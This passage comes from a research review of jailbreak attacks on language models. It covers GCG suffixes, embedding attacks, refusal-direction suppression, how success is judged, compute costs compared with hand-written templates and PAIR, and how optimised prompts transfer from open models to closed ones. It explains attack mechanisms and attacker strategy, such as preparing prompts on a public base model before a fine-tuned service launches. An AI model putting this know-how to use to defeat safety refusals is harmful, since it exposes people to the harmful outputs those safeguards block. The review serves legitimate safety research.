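The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the results. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request (1, −1), for a total of (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75, and the request's is 0.25.

The suffixes in successful GCG attacks contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the attention output as other kinds of added text, including hand-written instructions to comply. In some layers the suffix accounted for nearly all of the output, and the request for almost none. Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer with the strongest link. The correlation held when the researchers used only prompts that the model had refused, so high dominance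 isn't just a side effect of success. But the correlation is moderate, so much of the difference in how widely suffixes work must come from other factors.

Changing how much the suffix dominated the model's attention gave better evidence. When the researchers rewarded GCG for drawing attention to the suffix, the average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. The rise on Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 35.1% to 38.6%, was small compared with the uncertainty. They also weakened the 1% of contributions from the user's text that received the most attention. This cut the success rate of a set of attacks, chosen to succeed about 60% of the time, to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama, while scores on tests of general ability fell by about two points or less. The result supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that the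 change would work as a defence, because nobody had optimised those suffixes against the altered models.

### Optimising against the refusal direction

If suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction, an attacker should be able to optimise for that suppression directly instead of for an affirmative opening. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* tests this on Llama-2-7B-Chat by keeping GCG's search but replacing its loss with a measure of how strongly the activations point along the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

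The researchers tried five versions of the attack. One reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction at the single layer and position where it mattered most, and another tried to push the activations there in the opposite direction. The other three covered one layer at all positions, one position at all layers, and all layers and positions. Each version produced a universal suffix, which they tested on new requests using three measures of success.

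| Method | No stock refusal phrase | Llama Guard judged harmful | HarmBench judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix: one layer and position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix: opposite direction | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Suffix: one layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Suffix: one position | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix: all layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
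| Erasing the direction directly | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Every version equalled or beat GCG on the refusal-phrase measure, but the judges that read the answers found almost nothing harmful. The refusal-phrase measure was unreliable here, since it scored 39% of answers as successes even without an attack, when neither judge found any harm. The suffixes had mostly removed the wording of a refusal, as the embedding attack did on Llama-3.2-3B.

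This result is only weak evidence against the refusal-direction explanation, because ordinary GCG, which is known to work, also scored zero with both judges. Zou and colleagues' universal suffix had worked on 84% of new requests with the same model, and Qi and colleagues got harmful answers with GCG in at least a third of cases. The search in this experiment was short. The bottom row shows that Llama 2 does comply when the direction is removed, so the suffixes either didn't weaken it enough or weakened it in the wrong places.

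Timing may also have mattered. Erasing the direction removes it at every step, including while the model writes its answer. The suffix objectives covered only the prompt, so the direction could have returned once the model began answering. These objectives also dropped the affirmative opening. Wollschläger's suffixes and Ben-Tov's improved version of GCG kept it and added an internal goal, and both produced real jailbreaks.

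The researchers conclude that refusal is spread across the model, because the version covering all layers and positions did best. That ranking comes from the refusal-phrase measure. With the HarmBench judge, the version covering a single layer and position scored 4% and the all-layer version 1%, but both figures are too low to support a ranking. The all-layer version also couldn't suppress the refusal direction at every position, because the suffix doesn't affect the tokens before it.

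### How the explanations fit together

The explanations could describe successive stages of the same process. The suffix would dominate the attention at the template tokens, so less information about the harmful request would reach them. This would weaken the refusal direction and make an affirmative opening more likely. The model would then continue its answer because refusal training had little effect on later tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest a link between attention and the refusal direction, but they measured how much the suffix contributed, not which directions it strengthened or weakened, so the link remains untested.

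The explanations make different predictions for attacks without a suffix. Dubey and colleagues overcame refusals by adding random noise to the request's embeddings, and Li and colleagues did so by shifting those embeddings slightly. Neither attack added tokens that could take over the model's attention, but both could have weakened the refusal direction. Measuring that direction during such an attack would be a useful test. Attention capture also seems less important for hand-written jailbreaks, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found much lower dominance for the ones they tried.

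These explanations also imply different repairs. Training Llama 2 to refuse partway through an answer stopped GCG less well than it stopped prefilling, which suggests that shallow training isn't the whole problem. Nor does a single direction seem to be the whole mechanism, since erasing other directions that are independent of it also overcomes refusal.

Much of this evidence comes from small models. Qi and colleagues' main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues' largest model had 9 billion. Most of the attention results come from a model with 2 billion parameters, with some checks on models of up to 8 billion. Arditi and colleagues studied refusal directions in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the work on multiple directions only covered models of up to 14 billion.

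Larger models may be harder to stop from refusing, because Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models had larger groups of directions that controlled refusal. A suffix that suppressed one direction might leave enough of the others to trigger a refusal. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* offers a similar explanation for its results on Gemma 3, where the attack success rate, measured by refusal phrases, fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. But those results come from Soft-GCG, a faster search that aims for the usual affirmative opening and doesn't use the refusal direction. The researchers ran their activation-guided attack only on Llama 2. They also had limited computing power for the larger Gemma models, so the zero may reflect a search that was too short.

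## How do gradient attacks compare with hand-written jailbreaks?

We might expect gradient attacks to beat hand-written jailbreaks. Testing this means comparing success rates, which depend on who or what decides that an answer counts as a success.

### Judging the answers

The way to judge jailbreaks that takes the least compute is to search each reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", as many of the earlier experiments did. Suppose a model has been trained to refuse requests for limericks. This method counts the model as jailbroken if it replies with a soup recipe or repeats one word 50 times, but counts a refusal if it writes "I'm sorry this took so long" and then the limerick.

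*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares this method with GPT-4 as a judge. Three experts labelled 100 answers, and their majority vote served as the ground truth.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers counted as harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 62% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 4.8% | 13.2% |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how such errors distort a success rate:

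measured rate = true rate × share of successes the judge catches + (1 − true rate) × share of failures it counts as successes

Suppose one attack really works on 10% of requests and a better one works on 30%. With the error rates above, checking for refusal phrases would give success rates of 57% and 63%, while GPT-4 would give 13% and 29%. The phrase list inflates both rates and shrinks the difference between the attacks from 20 percentage points to 6.

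There is no standard correction, because the error rates depend on the answers being classified. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) reports a false positive rate of 23% for a phrase list, less than half the figure above. A small trained classifier in the same comparison missed 74% of the jailbreaks.

The choice of judge can also change a conclusion about which model is safer. Tan and colleagues used GCG to attack two small models with requests for harmful code. When they counted responses without a listed refusal phrase as successes, the attack success rate was 92.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 80.6% for Llama-3.2-1B, so the larger model looked clearly more robust. When GPT-4o judged the responses, the rates were 66.1% and 63.4%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. They dropped the phrase list for GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning and rarely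 uses a stock refusal in that reasoning.

Model judges vary too. On 300 answers in *JailbreakBench* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B each agreed with experts more than 90% of the time, compared with 78.3% for HarmBench's judge and 72.0% for the first version of Llama Guard. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard's agreement with people ranged from 77% to 93% depending on which model wrote the answers. Two newer judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% on each of two models.

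A judge can be equally accurate on two sets of answers and still bias the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine an attack that succeeds exactly half the time on each of two models, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first model and mostly misses on the second, the measured success rates could be 60% and 46%. The same could happen with two attacks on one model. They suggest that nonsense suffixes may produce more made-up answers than readable prompts do, and that judges may count these as real successes, which would inflate GCG's measured success rate.

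The harshest assessment comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by a group that includes Schwinn. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, used the automated judge StrongREJECT to flag harmful answers, and had people label 6,642 of the flagged answers. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of these (22%) harmful. The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently because it swapped two percentages. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of the same answers.

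This test deliberately left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the coin flip in the title describes how judges perform on doubtful cases. Those cases matter because every published success is an answer that some judge flagged. One attack in the study retries each request up to 10,000 times with random spelling changes, which gives it many chances to find an answer that the judge wrongly flags. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterward.

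People are the best available judges, but they are slow and they disagree. Two experts in *GuidedBench* (2025) gave the same label to 93.4% of 700 answers, and the paper warns against treating their labels as an absolute standard because even experts don't know everything. The results also depend on what labellers are asked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* asked them whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work, so a useless answer could count as a success, as it could in Schwinn and colleagues' experiments.

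### One attempt or hundreds

Huang and colleagues reported that varying Llama-2-13B's sampling settings, with no adversarial prompt, succeeded on 89% of requests, while GCG succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues noted that the number of attempts may account for much of this difference. GCG was given one answer per request, after 500 steps of optimisation, while the other method was given 392 and kept the most promising. Over 392 attempts, even an answer with a 1% chance of appearing each time would almost certainly turn up at least once.

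One study sent Llama-2-7B each request 50 times without a jailbreak, using very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In an earlier study with the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies' judges weren't identical, and some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using dating apps. Even so, a jailbreak that needs 50 tries should have to beat 50 tries without it, a baseline many papers don't report.

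### What each attack requires

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* introduced PAIR, an alternative to both hand-written templates and gradient attacks. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after each failure, using the target's reply as a guide.

| | Template | Model-written rewriting | GCG suffix | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text only | Text only | Full parameters to create, text to reuse | Full parameters to create, direct input of vectors to use |
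| Human skill | Inventiveness to write, almost none to copy | Little after setup | Little after setup | Little after setup |
| Compute per step | One answer | One answer and one rewrite | Often more than a hundred runs of the model | One forward and one backward pass |
| Readability | Usually ordinary prose | Ordinary prose | Usually nonsense | Not text |
| Reuse across requests | Built in | New wording each time | Possible with a universal suffix | Possible with universal vectors |
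| Detection by a hosted service | Easy once the template is known | Harder, because the wording varies | Easy for a filter that looks for unnatural text | A text-only service can't receive it |

The clearest difference is that gradient attacks need access to a model's parameters, while hand-written jailbreaks need only a chat interface. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) catalogue 34 attacks in *SoK*, of which only six need white-box access. They consider attacks through an ordinary chat interface the broader practical threat because these require no inside access and use less computation per attempt. The access advantage disappears with an open-weight model, since every attacker can have the parameters.

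The skill each kind of attack requires is harder to compare. Someone had to think of asking for an answer in Base64, but thousands of people could then copy the idea. GCG is automated, so it can produce a new suffix for each model and request without new ideas from the attacker. Xu and colleagues point out that hand-written attacks tend to reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect and less robust. A developer can train a model to refuse a popular role-play, as apparently happened with Claude v1.3, and attackers then have to invent another.

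GCG suffixes are also easy to detect because they look like nonsense. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) built a filter from counts of neighbouring token pairs in ordinary text. It let through 99.9% of normal prompts and caught standard GCG suffixes, but when they made GCG avoid rare pairs, its average success rate fell only from 28% to 24%. Detectability doesn't matter when attackers run the model on their own computers, where there is no filter.

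### Counting the computation

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare the cost of attacks in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual sums and multiplications that a computer performs. They use a standard approximation:

FLOPs for one run ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1.4 trillion operations, or 1.4 TFLOPs, to process 100 tokens. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on the graphics card or the quality of the software.

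The study compares GCG, PAIR and a template attack that picks at random from eight options, most of them from Wei and colleagues' work. Each attack had up to ten steps per request. After each step, Llama-3.1-8B judged the answer, and the attack stopped at the first success. The researchers ran each attack with ten random seeds on 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench.

The experiments used ten models. Four were versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 saved at successive stages of training: the base model, then after fine-tuning on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Three were Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The others were Qwen3-4B, a version of it with extra safety training called SafeRL, and Qwen3-8B, which was used only to test transfer.

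The main measure is the average computation used per request by the time half the requests have succeeded. These are the HarmBench results, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Model | GCG | Model-written rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base | 59.3 TFLOPs (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, example answers | Never reached half (31%) | Never (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
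| Tulu 3, preferences | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, checkable tasks | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Never (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

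On every model, templates needed the least computation to reach a 50% success rate, while GCG needed the most on the models where it reached that rate. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG took about 18 times as much computation as templates and ten times as much as rewriting. It also had the lowest success rate after ten steps on every model except the two that all three attacks broke almost completely.

More training didn't always make a model safer. Tulu 3 was hardest to jailbreak after it was trained on example answers, and both later training stages made it more vulnerable. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few adversarial prompts, and that rewarding the model for solving tasks may have made careful refusals a lower priority.

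The computation needed also varied by topic. On SafeRL, templates took about five times as much computation for the most demanding category of harm as for the least demanding. JailbreakBench gave nearly the same rankings, with 482.0 TFLOPs for GCG on Qwen2.5-7B and 23.2 for templates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from an independent benchmark, because some of JailbreakBench's requests come from HarmBench and the same model judged both.

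The paper also reports an "average efficiency" in risk per TFLOP, but its formula divides the area under the curve of risk against computation by the total computation, which gives an average risk with no units. The other two measures are safer to rely on.

### What the totals include

The effort needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold for GCG from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model gives strong protection against GCG and little against templates, but much of the difference comes from how they counted effort.

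The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so GCG needs about 15 times as much compute on it for the same number of steps. Most of the 20-fold increase therefore comes from the model's size. Each answer to a template also takes about 15 times as much compute, so it is odd that the total for templates rose only 2.8-fold.

The paper's formulas include a run of the 8-billion-parameter judge after every step, which takes the same compute whatever the size of the target. This fixed amount hides how much the compute for the attack itself grows with the target. Ten answers from the smallest Qwen model would take only about 3 TFLOPs at the lengths the paper gives, so most of the 8.2 TFLOPs for templates must come from the judge. A person could read the answers instead, which would remove the judge's compute, but PAIR uses the judge's verdict to generate its next prompt.

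The reported totals don't follow from the formulas either. According to the paper, the judge processes about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens each time. One judgement of that length would take 29 to 35 TFLOPs, several times the 8.2 reported for the whole template attack on the smallest model. One step of GCG on an 8-billion-parameter model should take at least 168 TFLOPs, but the reported total for the Tulu 3 base model is 59.3. Both totals would be about right if the lengths were in characters, at roughly four to a token, but this is only a guess because the paper describes them as exact token counts.

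These problems probably don't change the ranking of GCG and templates. Each GCG step takes the equivalent of 131 forward passes over the prompt, while a template needs one answer. Removing the judge would make templates appear to need even less compute. The 18-fold gap and the 2.8-fold increase are much less certain.

Both attacks were fast enough that the time needed would hardly deter a determined attacker. GCG took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card to attack 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each. Templates and rewriting took 9 to 18 seconds.

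### Limits of the comparison

Ten steps is very few for GCG, which ran for 500 in its original paper. Each step changes one token, so most of the suffix could still be the arbitrary text it started with. A longer search could have raised GCG's success rates and reached 50% on the models where it fell short, but it wouldn't have reduced the compute needed on the models where GCG had already reached that rate. At 500 steps, an unsuccessful search could take an hour or more per request.

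A universal suffix could reduce the compute GCG needs per request. The study counts a new search for every request, but if an attacker used 10,000 TFLOPs to find one suffix and applied it to 1,000 requests, the search would add only 10 TFLOPs to each. The comparison also leaves out the effort of the people who invented the templates, and both omissions favour templates.

Another weakness is that the judge was given the current prompt instead of the original request, even though PAIR rewrites requests. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR started with a request about pirating files without getting caught. By the tenth step, the prompt had become a question about sharing open-source software efficiently, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. Xu and colleagues define success by the original request, which would have excluded this case. The judge also received only the first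 1,000 characters of each prompt, so if a long role-play came first, the request could have been cut off.

The success rates for GCG also look high. It reached 81% on Qwen2.5-3B and 36% on Qwen3-4B after ten steps, whereas Ciosek and colleagues measured 49.4% and 5.0% on the same benchmark. Having ten chances to pass the judge may explain part of the difference. In the paper's example of the template attack, a template that failed on the second attempt succeeded on the tenth, and one of the eight options was the bare request. The results table doesn't include a baseline of sending the bare request ten times, so it is hard to tell how much any of the three attacks contributed.

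### Are gradient attacks the stronger threat?

Boreiko and colleagues also counted FLOPs but got a different ranking. They tested ten models from before 2025, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, and gave each a system prompt that told it to be safe. On average, GCG succeeded on 28% of requests and PAIR on 13%. They conclude that searching for tokens works much better than having a model rewrite the request.

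Several differences could explain the disagreement with *Risk Under Pressure*. A safe system prompt makes simple attacks less effective. The two studies also used different rewriting models, ran GCG for different amounts of time, and judged the answers differently. If many of the successes that *Risk Under Pressure* counted for PAIR were harmless answers to harmless rewrites, a stricter judge would have reduced PAIR's lead.

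The best attack in Boreiko and colleagues' study combined a hand-written template with a suffix search. It put the request inside the template, added a suffix, then changed the suffix's tokens at random and kept the changes that lowered the loss. This requires token probabilities but no gradients. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests on average and beat every other attack on all ten models. The average doesn't separate the template's effect from the search's, but it shows that an attacker can do much better than standard GCG without gradients.

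Gradient attacks are therefore not always the stronger threat. On a model without special defences, an attacker will usually do better to start with a hand-written template, which takes less compute and often works. Schwinn and colleagues also found that hand-written templates matched their embedding attack on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 2.

The case for optimisation is better on models trained to resist readable attacks. SafeRL's extra training lowered the success rate of rewriting from 98% to 75%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on natural-language prompts, which GCG's suffixes don't resemble. This is only one pair of models, but a developer who tested SafeRL with rewriting alone would have seen an improvement and missed the greater vulnerability to GCG. Gradients can direct the search towards a particular model's weaknesses, including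 ones a person wouldn't have thought of.

Embedding attacks strengthen that case, but neither of these comparisons includes them. They are fast and succeed on circuit-breaker models, which makes them a more serious alternative to templates for anyone who runs the model privately.

Such an attacker can also use both approaches. Ten tries with templates failed on only 6% of the HarmBench requests to Qwen2.5-7B, so the attacker would need the more compute-intensive gradient search only for those.

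## Do prompts found on open models work on closed ones?

GCG and embedding attacks need the target's gradients, so an attacker can't run them on a closed model. But the attacker could run GCG on a downloaded model and paste the resulting suffix into a closed model's chat window. This relies on transfer, which is when an attack succeeds on a model other than the one it was optimised on.

If prompts transferred reliably, attackers could use open-weight models to develop attacks on services whose parameters are secret. A GCG search tests many thousands of candidate suffixes, and a provider that received them all as queries could limit or ban the account. With transfer, the attacker tests the candidates on their own hardware, and the provider sees only a few finished prompts. Releasing one model could then make others less safe, including models from companies that have never published any parameters.

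Only text prompts can transfer to a text-only service, because the attacker has no way to submit optimised vectors. Even if a service accepted vectors, those optimised on another model would probably not work, because each model learns its own embedding table and the vectors may not be the same length. Every chat model accepts text, though models may divide it differently, so one might read "kettle" as two tokens and another as one.

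An attacker can also optimise a single suffix on several open models at once, hoping that a suffix that works on all of them will work on other models too. Zou and colleagues note that GCG can add the models' gradients directly if the models share a tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Otherwise the gradients can't be added directly, because their entries refer to different tokens.

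### The 2023 results on closed models

Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, and a third using those plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight chat model. They tested the suffixes on 388 requests to five closed models, all long since superseded.

| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
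| Request and an instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Each of these in turn until one worked | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The running text of the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, without explaining why these differ from its table.

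The last row describes what a real attacker would do, since trying four prompts takes little effort. It is also the measure most generous to the attack. PaLM-2 was at a further disadvantage because the researchers checked eight of its answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied, which gave the attack up to 32 chances per request across the four prompts.

No single suffix worked best on every model. Joining the three suffixes greatly improved the result on GPT-3.5 but worsened it on GPT-4, where the long input more often produced confused requests for clarification. Adding Guanaco to the source models raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, but this compares one suffix with the better of two others, so chance may explain some of the difference.

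In one run on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models, optimising for longer eventually reduced transfer. Success on closed models rose during the first half of the search as the loss fell, then declined in the second half while the loss kept falling slowly. The suffix had apparently begun to exploit quirks of the source models. An attacker therefore can't tell from the loss when to stop, and would have to test suffixes on the closed model or on an open one kept out of the search.

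One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5 with a transferred prompt, and the model then complied with nearly all of them.

Claude 2's low rate isn't clear evidence of better refusal training, because Zou and colleagues suspected that its chat page filtered out some requests before they reached the model. They had also told the companies about the attack before publishing it, and expected the prompts in the paper to stop working.

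### Weaker transfer between open models

Open-weight models allow a cleaner test, because researchers know no hidden filter or later patch affected the result. In *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) optimised one suffix on the same four kinds of source model and tried it on four open-weight models. They also tried simply telling the model to start by agreeing.

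| Model | Suffix: no stock refusal phrase | Suffix: judged harmful | Plain instruction: judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 73% | 77% | 87% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 63% | 21% | 54% |
| Marcoroni-7B | 95% | 50% | 64% |
| Llama-2-7B-LoRA | 95% | 41% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that GCG suffixes don't transfer strongly. But when they measured success by the absence of refusal phrases, the suffix did better on two of the models it wasn't optimized on than on Vicuna. The weak transfer appears only when a judge assesses whether the answers were harmful. One reason is that a model may treat the suffix as part of its task. Their suffix happened to contain words about a programming tutorial, and when they asked Marcoroni for a malicious script, it wrote a harmless teaching example.

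Success rates of 21% to 50% on unfamiliar models could still be useful to an attacker. But the comparison leaves out the bare requests, so it is unclear how many of them these models would have answered without the attack. Marcoroni itself was also the judge, and it classified each answer as harmful or not from its text alone.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, corrected for the missing baseline by measuring the gain from each suffix:

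gain = success rate with the suffix − success rate without it

A later study made three suffixes for each group of source models used in the original experiments and tested them on 13 open-weight models, with Llama Guard judging the answers. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain was zero, with negative gains counted as zero.

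Meade and colleagues noticed that the resistant models had all been trained on preferences between answers. Models trained for safety only on example answers were much easier to attack, whether the suffix came from the same model or another one. Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B were especially vulnerable to transferred suffixes, even though Saferpaca refused nearly all harmful requests when not under attack.

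Preference training can't be a complete explanation, because GPT-3.5 had it too and Meade and colleagues still reproduced the transfer to that model, though they found little transfer to GPT-4. Tulu 3 also became easier to attack with GCG after preference training, as the previous section showed. The quality of the safety data probably matters more than which training method is used.

More surprisingly, suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. But suffixes optimised directly on the 13B model gained only 4 percentage points there on average, or one request out of 25. A suffix that barely works on its own model is unlikely to work on another, so these failures are better evidence of a weak search than of poor transfer. Zou and colleagues' universal suffix worked far better on the 7B model, which shows that much stronger suffixes exist.

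The failure of the Vicuna suffixes is better evidence, because GCG works well on Vicuna. It limits the 2023 results more than it contradicts them. Suppose three suffixes succeed on 0%, 0% and 60% of requests to some model. Meade and colleagues, who averaged over runs, would report 20%, while someone who tried every suffix would report at least 60%. The average better predicts whether a given suffix will transfer, but an attacker who can run several searches and a few test queries cares more about the best suffix.

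Ehghaghi and colleagues tested transfer to Qwen3-8B, a newer open-weight model that they treated as closed. Within ten steps of GCG on a different model, the attack had succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so they infer that more computation wouldn't have helped. Ten steps are too few to establish that, and they don't report how often Qwen3-8B answered the same requests without a suffix.

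The paper is inconsistent about which model the suffixes came from. Its description of the experiment names an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, but the results for both benchmarks name Qwen2.5-0.5B. The latter is more likely, since it appears in the discussion, tables and figures. The source model affects how to interpret the 15%. Tulu 3 is built on Llama, so its suffixes would have transferred between unrelated families, whereas those from Qwen2.5-0.5B would have transferred to a larger, newer model in the same family. If the source was Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack lost most of its strength even within a family, since GCG had succeeded on almost every request with that model itself.

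### When to expect transfer

Zou and colleagues attribute their high success rate on GPT-3.5 to the fact that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Earlier research on image classifiers found that attacks transfer better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs than between independent models. If Vicuna learned to refuse by imitating ChatGPT, the two may share some gaps in what they refuse.

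They proposed testing this by training similar copies of other closed models. The paper includes a partial test, in which a suffix optimised on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had a higher average success rate on closed models than suffixes from other sources. The average covers several closed models, so it doesn't show whether the improvement was on Claude. Imitation also doesn't obviously explain why suffixes optimised only on Vicuna worked on about a third of requests to Google's PaLM-2.

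Prompts also transfer better between related models. The clearest recent figures come from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which tested prompt injection rather than requests the model should refuse. It ran GCG on Qwen3-4B and tried the resulting prompts on larger Qwen3 models without further optimisation.

| Target | Text optimised for one task | Universal text |
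|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |

The universal text worked less well on the source model but better on all three related models. Text optimised for one task probably overfits, as a suffix does when the search runs long.

Many companies download an open-weight language model, fine-tune it on their own data, and sell access to the result. The original public model is likely to be the closest relative of the private one that an attacker can find. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who knows which public model a company started from but can't see the fine-tuned version, its training data or even its answers.

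The researchers used GCG on several public chat models and tested the prompts on five fine-tuned versions of each. Prompts found on a fine-tuned model's own base transferred significantly better than prompts found on unrelated models. Fine-tuning for a narrow task, such as customer service, changes the model's internal activations fairly little and so leaves many of the weaknesses in place. An attacker could therefore prepare prompts for a service before it launches.

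Their transfer success rate counts only prompts that work on both models:

transfer success rate = prompts that work on both the source and the target ÷ all prompts

If 60 of 100 prompts work on the base model and 30 of those also work on the fine-tuned one, the rate is 30%, even though half of the prompts that worked on the base model transferred. A low rate can therefore mean either poor transfer or a weak attack on the base model, which makes sources harder to compare.

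*One Leak Away* also describes a way to improve transfer. A simple classifier, given only the base model's activations, could predict which successful prompts would work on fine-tuned versions, and the researchers used its predictions to steer the search towards such prompts. The information needed for transfer was evidently present in the public model before anyone fine-tuned it, so keeping the fine-tuning data private may protect a company less than it hoped.

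*Snare* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Suffixes from the base model stopped working after fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. But this fine-tuning seems to have been part of a defence designed to disrupt suffix searches. Both findings can be true if ordinary fine-tuning leaves the weaknesses in place and training aimed at them can remove some.

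### What makes a suffix transfer

Suffixes can transfer better in one direction between two models than in the other. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen2.5-3B than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama. Llama was the harder of the two to jailbreak. This may explain the difference, since a suffix strong enough to overcome Llama's refusals would be more than strong enough for Qwen, while one that barely works on Qwen would fail on Llama.

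The researchers looked for the cause in the refusal direction. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four open-weight models. For each pairing of request and suffix, they measured the push away from refusal:

push = strength along the refusal direction without the suffix − strength with it

Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), and adding a suffix changes the activations from (3, 1) to (1, 2). The push is 3 − 1 = 2, and the shift perpendicular to the refusal direction is 2 − 1 = 1.

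Suffixes transferred more often when they pushed the model's activations further from the refusal direction, and when the request activated that direction only weakly without a suffix. Movement perpendicular to the refusal direction mattered less, and its effect varied between models. Similarity in meaning between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success on any model, although Ball and colleagues had expected a suffix made for one request to work better on similar ones. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

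Results on transfer conflict partly because transfer depends on the strength of the suffix and how firmly the target refuses, as well as on how closely the models are related. But an attacker can't use these factors to predict success on a closed model, because measuring the suffix's effect inside that model would require access to its activations.

The attacker can instead use a more varied set of source models. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) presents a search that tests token changes without computing gradients, so it can combine models with different tokenizers. Adding Llama 3 to a group of older source models raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%. The paper attributes the gain to the different tokenizer, but Llama 3 differs from the other models in many other ways. The percentages also fit a test of only 41 requests, which would mean successes rose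 from five to nine. Still, the result suggests that open-weight models can be useful for developing attacks even when their gradients aren't used.

### Closed models of 2025 and 2026

The prompt-injection experiment with Qwen3-4B included four closed models from 2025. Success was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, text optimised for one task succeeded 1.9% of the time, and universal text 7.7%. All of this text had already worked on Qwen3-4B, so a failure to find text that worked on the open model can't explain the low rates.

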